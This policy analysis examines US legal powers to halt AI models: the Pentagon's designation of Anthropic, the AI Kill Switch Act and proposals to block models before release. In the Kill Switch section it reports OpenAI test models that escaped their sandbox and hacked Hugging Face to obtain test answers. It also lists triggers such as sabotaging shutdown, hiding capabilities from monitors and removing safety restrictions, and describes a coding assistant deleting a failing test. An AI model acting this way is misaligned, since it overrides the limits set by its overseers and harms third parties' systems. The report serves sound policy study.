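### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is the fullest test so far of whether a power created for another purpose can be used against an AI company. The Pentagon can exclude suppliers that pose a "supply chain risk" under either 10 U.S.C. 3252 or the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that suppliers might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems.

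The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms, in which no one had found malicious code in Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic would not drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating its product as essential to national security.

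On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and on 3 March he signed the formal designation under both laws.

Neither law lets the Pentagon stop a company from selling to the public. Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic would have come much closer to halting deployment. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also sells to the military, so it would have had to choose between them. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

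### Two courts, two answers

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Challenges under section 3252 start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic therefore sued in both Washington and California on 9 March.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond before blacklisting it. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an "adversary", and that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms.

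The government had little evidence. Its whole case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government stopped relying on the claim. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

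Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the Washington case, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling left it free to do, but a weaker reason to label the company a threat.

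On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one, in the first appeals ruling in the dispute (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026)). The majority gave the act's key verbs their ordinary dictionary meanings, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It read "manipulate" a system as control it skilfully and "deny" its use as decline to allow it, so the company's motives did not matter. The majority also rejected the speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of contract terms and not on its speech (Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026)).

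Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the act at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority had treated the open enforcement of a contract as a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic, shares that concern. The ruling could also discourage safety measures, because a developer might now face exclusion for refusing to remove a restriction from a model.

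The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. Section 3252 requires a risk that an adversary might "subvert" a system, while the 2018 act uses the looser "manipulate". The courts also differed in how much they trusted the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit said national security assessments called for more deference. Lin accepted that the government deserved deference but found no specific risk to defer to. The D.C. Circuit had already taken its approach in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

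On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

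### The need for authority from Congress

A president who ordered a model offline without citing any statute would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him that power.

Anthropic cited *Youngstown* in challenging Trump's order to federal agencies, but Judge Lin held that the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. It was the only claim she rejected outright. That rejection may not matter much for halt orders, because Trump's order concerned what the government itself used, whereas a halt order would interfere with private business, as Truman's seizure of the steel mills did.

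*Youngstown* is less useful against an official who cites a statute but misreads it. Lin relied on a later Supreme Court decision, which held that a president who exceeds the authority granted by a statute does not violate the Constitution for that reason alone. Lutnick cited two legal provisions in June, so a court would mainly have had to decide what those provisions allow.

Courts then apply the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that agencies will need new legislation before they can require approval for AI models. This conclusion is more persuasive because the paper favours requiring approval. The government could reply that suspending one model for a few weeks is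 a much smaller step than licensing every model. But if its reading of an old law would let it suspend any American model, a court might consider everything that reading would allow, not just the first suspension.

### Speech in code and model outputs

The First Amendment's protection of a model may depend on which part the government restricts. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms and the text that people use a model to produce, but not the weights.

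Arguments about whether model weights are speech draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish his encryption program. The courts treated his source code as speech because people can read it and learn from it, but the appeals court did not extend this to object code. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can read an argument in billions of numbers. However, *Bernstein* is not binding, and the Supreme Court never heard it. Because researchers also publish weights for others to study, a ban on releasing an open-weight model might raise a stronger speech claim than an order to switch off a hosted one.

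If the First Amendment does apply, making a company get permission before release is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that courts distrust most. To justify the classic form, such as an order not to publish research, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat limits on a model's release as a milder, administrative form, which is lawful with proper safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short time limit and prompt review by a judge, and it put the burden of proof on the censor. Lutnick's June order included none of these safeguards.

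The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. In 2024, Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app, which had about 170 million American users, or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. It assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted that Congress had a reason unrelated to what people said on the app, which was to stop China from collecting their data. The Court gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do and did not demand proof that it had already happened.

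A law aimed at models that can break into power grids could rely on the same reasoning, because it would target what the model can do and not the opinions it expresses. Passage by Congress would also help, since courts blocked Trump's emergency order against TikTok but upheld an act of Congress against the same app.

An official who halts an American company's model overnight would have less claim to the deference the Court showed in the TikTok case. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and the ruling rested on a foreign adversary's control of TikTok. Congress had also studied the problem for years and given ByteDance 270 days to sell.

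### Notice, evidence and compensation

The right to a hearing comes from the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) concerned a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered, on national security grounds, to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the government should have told the company its reasons, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could keep classified evidence secret. In August 2026 the same court required similar steps before the Pentagon could label Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a Chinese military company.

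In a real emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. Courts have allowed this when officials freeze a suspected terrorist group's money, because a warning would give the group time to move it. Officials might also argue that a jailbreak spreading online leaves no time for a hearing first. But under the cases Lin applied, they must show why that particular danger cannot wait, and a general appeal to national security is not enough.

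A hearing can also prevent mistakes. Anthropic could have corrected Michael's main error in an afternoon by explaining how the Pentagon installs Claude. Lutnick's June letter contained no facts for the company to rebut.

A developer that proves it never got a fair hearing might still have to keep its model offline. In *Hesai*, and in earlier cases about terrorist designations, the D.C. Circuit found that the government had followed an unfair procedure but left the designations in place while officials reconsidered.

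The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A temporary halt would probably not count as a taking, because the developer keeps its weights and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically one. A company would find it even harder to show that an 18-day suspension like the one in June was a taking.

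Compelled access is riskier for the government. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that revealing trade secrets could be a taking if the government had promised to keep them confidential. The government might therefore owe a developer compensation if it forced the developer to share technical details with partners that compete with it. Seizing a model's weights would raise the takings issue most directly. The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

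### What a new statute could settle

Congress could remove doubts about authority by specifying which agency may halt a model and which model capabilities would permit it to do so. It could meet most due-process objections by letting the agency halt a model immediately for a few days, then requiring it to disclose its unclassified evidence and defend the order before a judge. The same timetable would help answer prior-restraint objections. A compensation clause would address objections to compelled access, although a frontier model would be hard to price.

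Even a well-drafted law would leave free speech questions unsettled, especially for open-weight models and published research, because Congress cannot decide by statute how far the First Amendment reaches. An agency could also follow every step of the law and still violate the Constitution if it halted a model to punish the developer for criticising the government. Congress could make such retaliation easier to detect by requiring the agency to give written reasons and to treat models with similar abilities equally.

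Judges would still have to decide how much to trust the agency. Congress can tell them to examine the evidence, but they may disagree about how closely to look when officials warn of an attack, as the courts in California and Washington did.

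## The AI Kill Switch Act

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its staff had contained the intrusion without knowing which model was responsible, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. On 23 July, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down a model. The bill would give the government a clearer power than the export law Commerce used in June, but it might not have covered either of the incidents its sponsors cite.

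### The breach at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) explains that it was running an internal test of hacking ability on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had relaxed the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI believes the models were only trying to get a good score.

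OpenAI's security team noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face was already containing the breach when the two companies made contact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents earlier, on 27 June, but that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later found that the agents had also reached other companies' systems.

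The two companies ended the incident without a government order. Hugging Face removed the intruder, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. A shutdown power would have helped only if officials had known about the agents sooner or if OpenAI had refused to act.

### Which companies and models the bill covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The text on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, so the sponsors seem to have drafted it before the incident became public.

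The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company must follow the rules if it operates such a system, offers it to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill also covers companies that build another developer's model into their own products, if they meet the other conditions. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A developer that publishes a model's weights without running a service probably falls outside the bill.

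The revenue test is seriously ambiguous because the money must come "from such technology", which could mean one model or all of a company's expensive models together. If it means one model, a new release cannot qualify in its first year, because it earned nothing the year before. Under that reading, DHS could not have ordered Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, offline before 2027. If it means all of the expensive models together, Anthropic's earlier sales could bring Fable 5 under the bill on the day of its release.

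The same phrase affects internal deployment, which the bill never mentions. A prototype can be expensive enough to count as covered technology, but the company is covered only if it also makes "such technology" available to others. On the narrow reading, a model that only employees use is exempt. On the broad reading, OpenAI qualifies because of its commercial models, and DHS could argue that OpenAI's prototypes are covered too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) takes the narrow view.

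DHS could settle the question by regulation. Acting through the director of CISA, it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems and how developers distribute their weights. These updates would let the rules keep up with the technology, but the department that issues shutdown orders would also decide which companies are subject to them.

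### The duty to keep a working switch

DHS would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, also lists throttling, or slowing a model down, as a required ability. But in the bill's text, throttling is one of several milder measures that DHS must consider when it writes the rules, along with disabling a single capability and moving customers to an earlier version of the model.

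Such alternatives could make a halt much less disruptive. A power company that uses a model to manage repairs could switch to the previous version instead of losing the service. The bill directs DHS to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but DHS could do so and still require only an off switch.

The bill does not require companies to test their switches before an emergency. DHS would publish standards for shutting models down, but these would be voluntary and could come up to 90 days after the deadline for the binding rules. The bill requires an inspection only after a company confirms that it has carried out an order, so a faulty switch could go undetected until then.

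The power to suspend accounts is broader than the bill's title suggests. A company would need to be able to suspend any user whom DHS identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service. DHS could order a suspension only after a serious incident, but the text does not require the user to have been involved in it.

### What would allow a shutdown order

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

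- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a model down, or interference with one;
- behaviour that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by a model of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system;
- a loss of control, in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

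None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (a controlled test in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses) or "other structured testing".

The loss-of-control trigger sets no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that deleted a failing test instead of fixing the program could arguably be pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that DHS's response must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which would make a national shutdown hard to justify in such a case.

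The bill would give DHS no power to act before an incident. If testers found that a newly released model could disable power grids but no incident had occurred, DHS could not order it offline. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the text mentions a credible risk only in the passage on designing the switch.

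Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face breach and the withdrawal of Fable 5, but the Fable 5 case fits the bill's triggers poorly. Amazon's researchers had persuaded the model to write code that exploited a software flaw, and nobody reported deaths or economic damage from it. A model that gives users what they ask for isn't clearly pursuing a goal of its own. DHS could argue that the model was acting against its developer's instructions, which the bill gives as an example of losing control in a "high-stakes context". Anthropic could respond that the researchers were conducting a structured test.

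The Hugging Face breach is closer to what the triggers describe, but it began during a test. DHS might argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's live network was not one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the agents were still taking the test when they broke in. Broadband Breakfast also notes that one of the models was unreleased. DHS could have tried to act against GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale by the time OpenAI disclosed the breach, but customers would have lost a product because of a mistake in how OpenAI tested it.

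Congress could fix the testing exception by limiting it to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. Companies could still provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, but they would not be exempt if that behaviour reached someone else's computers.

### The order and its review

DHS would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before acting, but it would not need their agreement. CAISI would have no formal role of its own.

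After receiving an order, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable and tell users how the order might affect them. It would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help investigators learn what went wrong. DHS would report its decision to Congress, though the bill sets no deadline. DHS would not have to show the company its evidence for the decision.

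| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| How long can an order last? | No maximum and no expiry date |
| Must DHS renew it? | No |
| Can the company appeal to DHS? | Yes, within 48 hours, but the order stays in force; if DHS does not answer within five days, the appeal fails |
| Can a court review it? | Yes, if the company petitions the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order; the court has no deadline |
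| When does the model return? | No criteria, conditions or procedure |
| Does the power cover internal deployment? | Not mentioned |

The appeal is fast but weak, because DHS can reject it by doing nothing. The company can go to court without waiting for DHS, but the case would go to the court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in September, partly out of deference to officials on national security. A short appeal with no duty to disclose evidence also does little to answer the due-process objections to emergency orders.

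A shutdown order with no end date might be proportionate at first but excessive by the fourth month, once the company has fixed the fault. By then the 60-day deadline for going to court would have passed, and the company would have to ask DHS to lift the order or find another legal route. DHS could also demand concessions unrelated to the incident, much as Anthropic made promises about future models when it was trying to get Fable 5 back.

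Customers would have even less protection, because the bill gives only the covered company a right to appeal. If the company chose to negotiate instead, as Anthropic did in June, a court might never examine the order.

### The fines

A company that defied an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum for other violations, such as failing to maintain a switch, is $2 million a day. If Anthropic had defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June controls, the most it could have owed is:

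18 × $20 million = $360 million

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine would be about 11% of daily revenue. If a halted model brought in more than that share, the company would lose more revenue by obeying than it would pay in fines for disobeying. This comparison overstates the incentive to disobey, because a company that switches off a model also saves the cost of running it.

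The same fine would be ruinous for a smaller company. One that barely met the $500 million threshold would have revenue of about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum fine would be more than 14 times that. A penalty set as a share of revenue, which Anthropic has proposed for a different power, would avoid this imbalance.

Besides relying on fines, DHS could ask the attorney general to seek a court order. A company that ignored the order would risk being held in contempt, which may deter the largest developers more than fines would.

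But the bill also excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. The exception covers the whole section, including emergency orders. A company whose switch failed could apparently leave a dangerous model running for 18 days while it made repairs and owe nothing. Congress probably meant to forgive paperwork errors and minor faults, and it could easily exclude shutdown orders from the exception.

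### A separate bill on reporting

DHS cannot respond to an incident until it learns of it, and the Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident after they become aware of it, almost as long as the June controls lasted. On 25 June, Moran introduced a separate bill, H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which has a shorter deadline and covers a much wider range of reportable dangers.

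It would require developers to report to the Commerce Department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of their models had shown dangerous behaviour or capabilities. Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models are covered, based on their capabilities or other thresholds. Reports would be due on:

- attempts to deceive evaluators, escape human oversight or resist shutdown;
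- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt at it;
- capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- an ability to speed up AI research without being prompted to, where this has serious security implications;
- near misses in which only luck or an outsider prevented serious harm.

Commerce would set a shorter deadline for reporting imminent or continuing dangers and would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of receiving such a report. A developer that failed to report could owe up to $2 million for each day of the violation.

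Under this bill, a capability is reportable even if the model has not yet caused an incident. The bill also covers models that are not sold, so it could apply to prototypes like OpenAI's. The exception for testing is narrower too. Developers need not report bad behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to provoke it, if customers are not using the model and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly when they do. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, but not hacking of another company.

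If OpenAI had recognised the danger when the alert arrived on 27 June, its report would have been due by 4 July, twelve days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. But the deadline depends on what the developer knows or reasonably believes, and OpenAI's staff had decided that the activity was not serious enough to stop the test. A reporting law gives companies a reason to investigate such alerts more carefully, but they may still misjudge them.

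Moran's bill encourages candour by barring officials from using an incident report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case against it over the incident. Officials may still use the report to prevent or reduce a danger. If Congress passed both bills, Commerce could send a report to DHS, which could probably use it to halt a model but not to fine the developer for the incident.

*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, quotes Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, as saying that the bill would let the government see dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate". The bill would also give the Commerce Department the reporting mandate that Mehta found missing.

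### Arguments over the shutdown power

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act say that companies should have to prove they can control what they sell. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own models. Beall argues that reliable controls would help developers sell AI for riskier work because customers would trust it more. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability, though that figure does not show how many want DHS to control it.

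Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process", and his office complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law in June. The bill would make the authority clearer, because DHS could halt a model for Americans and foreigners alike without arguing that a conversation with a chatbot is an export. The process is much less complete, because officials would still decide how long a halt should last and what would end it.

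Some conservatives see the bill as a threat. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, warned that it would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the bill requires a covered incident and a proportionate response, but the loss-of-control trigger is loose enough to give an aggressive official wide discretion. Adding a minimum level of harm and a short expiry date would answer much of this objection without weakening the government's response to a real emergency.

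TJ Marlin, who runs the security firm Guardrail Technologies, supports the idea in principle but doubts that a switch would solve the hardest problems. Marlin says in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that "detection is the real bottleneck", and that shutting down an agent does not undo what it has already done to a victim's network. Criminals might also steal the switch or fake a shutdown order, and the switch could not reach open or foreign copies of a model. The OpenAI case supports Marlin's point about detection, since the first alert did not lead anyone to stop the test.

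A shutdown also hurts people who depend on the model, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses. Cyber defenders could suffer most. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A company without such a backup could lose its main defensive tool during an attack if DHS halted the model it was using. The bill would let DHS spare trusted defenders by limiting an order to certain users, but it does not require this.

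The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions could make American AI less competitive, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The administration also has a diplomatic reason to dislike the bill's name. The day before Lieu introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026). A law with published triggers might reassure foreign customers more than an improvised export order like the one in June, but it would also confirm that Washington can switch off the models they rely on.

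### Prospects in Congress

By late October, the Kill Switch Act had 12 cosponsors, only two of them Republicans (Moran and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida), according to *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page from the legislation tracker PRIA. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Moran's reporting bill had two cosponsors by late August, both Democrats, according to PRIA's *AI Incident Reporting Act*.

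Lieu said in November that Congress could pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ended. If it does not, the bill will expire when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. They would then have a better chance of a House vote, because Democrats will have the majority there and Lieu will chair their caucus.

On 1 December, Lieu said he also planned to release a broader bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). He wants Congress to set general standards that states can strengthen, and to leave the details to agencies because the technology changes quickly. The speed of change is a good reason to let CISA adjust the thresholds for covered models, but it does not explain why the Kill Switch Act has no time limit on shutdowns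 or procedure for ending them.

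## US proposals to block a model before release

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS could act only after a model had caused an incident. Other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model before the public can use it. One of the most detailed comes from Anthropic, which would have to follow the rules it proposes. By December 2026 none of these proposals had become law.

### Anthropic's framework

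Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that build models taking more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rules address four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

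Each developer would test its models for these risks, publish a summary when it releases a more capable model, and publish a broader risk report at least every six months. It would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models, and publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

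A government agency would then read these documents. Under the option Anthropic describes for blocking or deterring unsafe models, the agency could act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with their safeguards.

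The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Separate civil penalties for skipping evaluations or failing to report incidents would rise with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue.

This power is limited as a way to block a release, because developers would publish the test summary when they deploy a model, and the agency might first read about a dangerous model on the day it goes on sale. A ban on "further" models would then stop only later models. The agency would have more warning if a risk report had already described the model, which is possible because those reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones.

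Anthropic also suggests several ways to prevent abuse of the power. Congress could require the agency to sue instead of issuing orders. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could get a temporary restriction that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Congress could also bar the agency from relying on its own view of the risk and require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Commerce would have struggled to meet that last condition in June, when it restricted Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 on sale.

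The framework does not make clear whether a prototype used only by a developer's staff counts as "deployed". Its definition of catastrophic risk includes developing, storing and using a model, but the fourth violation depends on the word "deployed", which the framework never defines. An agency could argue that such a prototype is deployed, since the framework refers to "internal model deployments". A developer could reply that the passage on blocking models is about releases. Congress would need to settle this, because the models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 included one that OpenAI never meant to release.

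Anthropic has an interest in these rules. It already publishes risk reports and works with outside evaluators, so compliance would cost it less than a rival that does neither. The proposal to stop the agency from acting on its own assessment also protects every large developer, including Anthropic, from a sceptical regulator. However, few companies ask for fines tied to their own worldwide revenue, and Anthropic wants the government to have powers that go beyond both current law and the proposals then before Congress.

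### The Senate negotiations

The proposal with the most powerful sponsors came from Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters made the terms public, and Stan (2026) summarises its report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

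A duty of care concerns how a company behaves, while a release block concerns what a model can do. A company might take every reasonable precaution and still build a model that can break into power grids. The government could not stop that model if the block applied only to companies that had breached their duty. A block on any unsafe model would let the government stop it, even though the company had met its duty.

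The draft's scope is also uncertain. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". If the bill covered only those threats, it would not address the hacking ability that has prompted every US intervention so far.

On 10 September, people involved in the talks told Gold that the senators might introduce the bill within a week. They soon disagreed about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could not consider a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

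Anthropic may have contributed to the delay. According to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, the three senators were near a deal when disagreements with the company put it on hold. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their models' risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. That is compatible with the framework, which would allow the government to block models only under tight limits. But Anthropic should explain which version of a blocking power it would accept, since it has publicly asked for one and reportedly resisted this version in private.

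### Bills that require testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times Anthropic's threshold. It has no revenue test, so a small company that trained such a system would have to take part.

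A developer would have to join the programme and give the energy secretary whatever the tests needed, which could include training data, source code and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without meeting those duties. The department would run classified tests, including attempts to break the safeguards, and give the developer a report on the risks. The fine for breaking the rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. For Anthropic, the minimum would be about half a percent of its daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

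The bill does not require a model to pass the tests before release, or even require the tests to be finished. If they showed that a model could help build a biological weapon, the developer could still release it, provided that it had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. In practice the department could delay a release by asking for more material, but it would have no clear authority to block one.

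Hawley and Blumenthal designed the programme to gather evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers might release several more generations of models before Congress received the first recommendations, so gathering evidence first would be reasonable only if Congress could wait several years to act.

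Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act in July 2026. It would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the bill would replace voluntary access under the June executive order with a mandatory NSA review, backed by penalties. Another bill would create an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, compared with the 30 days the government gets under the June order.

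Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has made the most restrictive proposal, which would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Unlike the other proposals, it would apply regardless of what testers found in a particular model. The government would not have to catch a dangerous model just before release, but the pause would also stop work on models that might have proved harmless or helped defenders.

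| Proposal | Who would test models | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | A company proposal, not a bill |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | In dispute | Talks stalled before the election |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Not passed |
| Warner bill | NSA | Not passed |
| AI Safety Board bill | The new board | Blocked by Cruz in September |
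| Sanders proposal | Nobody, since the ban needs no test | Sanders still pressing for it |

Hawley and Blumenthal urged the leaders of Congress to hold a vote in September, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

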